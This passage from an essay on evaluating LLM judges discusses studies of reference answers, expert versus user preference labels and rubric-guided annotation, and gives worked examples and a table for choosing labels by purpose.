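Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, made that comparison question by question. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One question is how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. By the end of the year the company has paid $3,000 but must record an expense of $7,875. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after finding that 15 of GPT-4's 40 reference answers were wrong or badly reasoned.

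Annotators then graded 1,200 answers from six models, with three grades per answer. The resulting dataset is called VERDICTS. In the pairwise test, each judge compared an answer the annotators had marked correct with one they had marked incorrect.

When GPT-4o used its own answer as a reference, its kappa with the experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it hadn't. On the second group its reference was wrong, which would have pushed it toward the wrong choice. But judges with no reference also did much worse on questions they couldn't answer. The next table gives kappas for the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, divided by whether the judge itself could answer them:

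| Reference given to the judge | Judge could answer | Judge couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o's answer, verified as correct | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Written by a person | 0.74 | 0.57 |

An expert can therefore help a judge a lot just by confirming that a model's answer is right, which should take much less than an hour. But a wrong reference is worse than no reference. Overall kappa was 0.21 when the researchers deliberately put errors into the references, and 0.46 without a reference.

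The annotators could see the human-written references, so some of the judges' improvement may come from using the same references. This isn't a problem if the references are correct, but checking the judges against the annotators can't reveal a mistake in the references.

### Specialists' preferences

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared an LLM judge's preferences with those of specialists. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 25 prompts in their own field. The judge, GPT-4, agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

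The judge reached those figures when told to act as an expert. Without that instruction, it reached 64% and 60%. With 25 prompts per field, each four-point difference amounts to one prompt, so the study gives little reason to think the instruction helped.

The specialists' reasons are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it used a few vague symptoms to tell someone what condition they probably had. GPT-4 often missed such problems. It also tended to treat more detail as greater clarity, while the specialists often preferred a short answer that wouldn't overwhelm a patient. An LLM judge and a clinician can therefore apply a criterion such as "is clear" differently.

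The effect of length on the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* suggests that expertise doesn't make preferences free of bias. JudgeBench and VERDICTS don't show how often ordinary voters choose a wrong answer, because their labels don't come from ordinary voters. A team can measure this for its own product by giving the same pairs of answers to specialists and users, then checking the pairs on which they disagree.

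### The limits of correctness

Correctness can't replace preference everywhere. Many travel plans or condolence letters are equally correct, but people still like some much more than others. Tan and colleagues' ordering allows for this by using style to choose between answers that are both correct.

But a strict ordering can give odd results. In VERDICTS, one wrong part made the whole answer wrong. An excellent explanation with a small arithmetic slip got the same label as nonsense, when a client might reasonably find that explanation more useful than a correct number with no explanation. Experts also disagree about correctness. All three grades agreed on "correct" or "incorrect" for only 54% of the answers, even though the professionals had designed their questions to have clear answers. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers with no consensus or a consensus of "not sure". So correctness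 labels reduce the problem of divided votes but don't remove it.

### Votes cast with the rubric in hand

Giving all annotators the same criteria can make them agree more. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) did this for websites built by AI. It started with votes from a public arena, where users had asked for a website and compared two models' attempts. Two experts then tried and judged 100 of the pairs. Counting ties, the experts agreed with each other 65.0% of the time and with the original users only 53.0%.

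The researchers concluded that the task needed more structure and introduced rubric trees. Each tree divides a request into what the user intended, how the page looks, and how it responds to use, and each branch ends in yes-or-no tests, such as whether a button works. Two annotators agreed 92.0% of the time with handwritten trees for 50 pairs, and 90.0% of the time with trees written by a language model. The researchers used generated trees for the rest of the benchmark, and agreement on a sample of the final labels was 89.7%.

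Much of this increase seems to come from ties. With ties excluded, agreement rose only from 91.3% without a rubric to 95.5% with the handwritten trees. The experts had usually agreed on the winner when both named one, so the trees probably helped mainly by getting them to agree on when two websites were equally good. The comparison is rough because the samples with and without a rubric contained different pairs.

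Higher agreement doesn't show that the new labels are closer to what users want. Li and colleagues regard the original votes as partly subjective, and that is a reasonable concern if the aim is to measure whether software works. But the original voters had asked for the websites, and a company that wants satisfied customers may care more about their votes than about those of two engineers following a checklist. Because a language model wrote the trees, the "human" labels also partly reflect the model's choice of criteria.

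### Why sharing a rubric makes the test circular

In the ibuprofen example, the general-purpose checklist favored answer B because it had no item about the drug interaction. If the annotators work through that checklist before they vote, most will choose B, and so will a judge that uses the same checklist. Their agreement shows that the judge can apply the checklist, but it can't show that the checklist left out the warning, because the annotators and the judge both used the same list.

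A shared rubric can also make a better one look worse. Suppose the winner under an old rubric matches people's uninstructed preference on 70% of pairs, and the winner under a new rubric on 80%. A judge finds the right winner under either rubric 90% of the time, and annotators who have been given the old rubric follow it 95% of the time. If all these errors are independent and there are no ties, the results are:

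| Votes used for the test | Judge with the old rubric | Judge with the new rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Cast with the old rubric in hand | 86% | 59% |
| Cast without a rubric | 66% | 74% |

A team that relied on the first row would reject the better rubric.

The *WebDevJudge* results may contain some of this bias. When judges scored one website at a time, they agreed with the labels more using the rubric trees than using five-point scales, but the annotators had used the trees too, which put the scales at a disadvantage. When judges compared two websites, a direct verdict did about as well as the rubric, so sharing the annotators' criteria apparently didn't make them better at choosing a winner. The best judge in the main test, GPT-4.1, agreed with the labels 70.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a person.

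Rubric-guided labels are appropriate when the rubric itself is the standard. If a hospital requires every discharge letter to list the patient's medicines, annotators should know that rule, because the test is whether the judge applies it correctly. In a preference test, annotators should vote before they see any criteria. If they might miss something important, the team can give them information without telling them how to weigh it, for example by letting them use the website or telling them which medicines interact.

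### Choosing the target

The right labels depend on what the team will use the judge for:

| Purpose of the judge | Target | Labels to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the version of a product that users will like | User preference | Votes from people like the users, without a rubric and with a clear rule for ties |
| Checking answers in medicine, finance or code | Expert correctness | Experts' verdicts, with verified reference answers where possible |
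| Rating toxicity, tone or cultural sensitivity | Distribution of views | Every rating that each annotator finds reasonable, with results for each relevant group |
| Enforcing a written policy | Correct application of the policy | Verdicts from annotators who have the policy in front of them |

Some products need more than one target. A medical assistant's answers should be both safe and clear, and patients can judge clarity, but their votes are a poor test of safety. The team can have pharmacists reject unsafe answers first, then ask patients to choose among the rest. But a judge that automatically eliminates answers has to make very few mistakes, as T-Tech found with its fixed rule.

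It also helps to report the judge's accuracy separately for each group it is checked against. Suppose a judge using a checklist agrees with patients on 80% of pairs and with pharmacists on 60%, while a judge using a weighted domain rubric agrees with patients on 60% and with pharmacists on 80%. Both average 70%, which hides that the checklist is better for predicting what patients like and the rubric is better for predicting what pharmacists would recommend.
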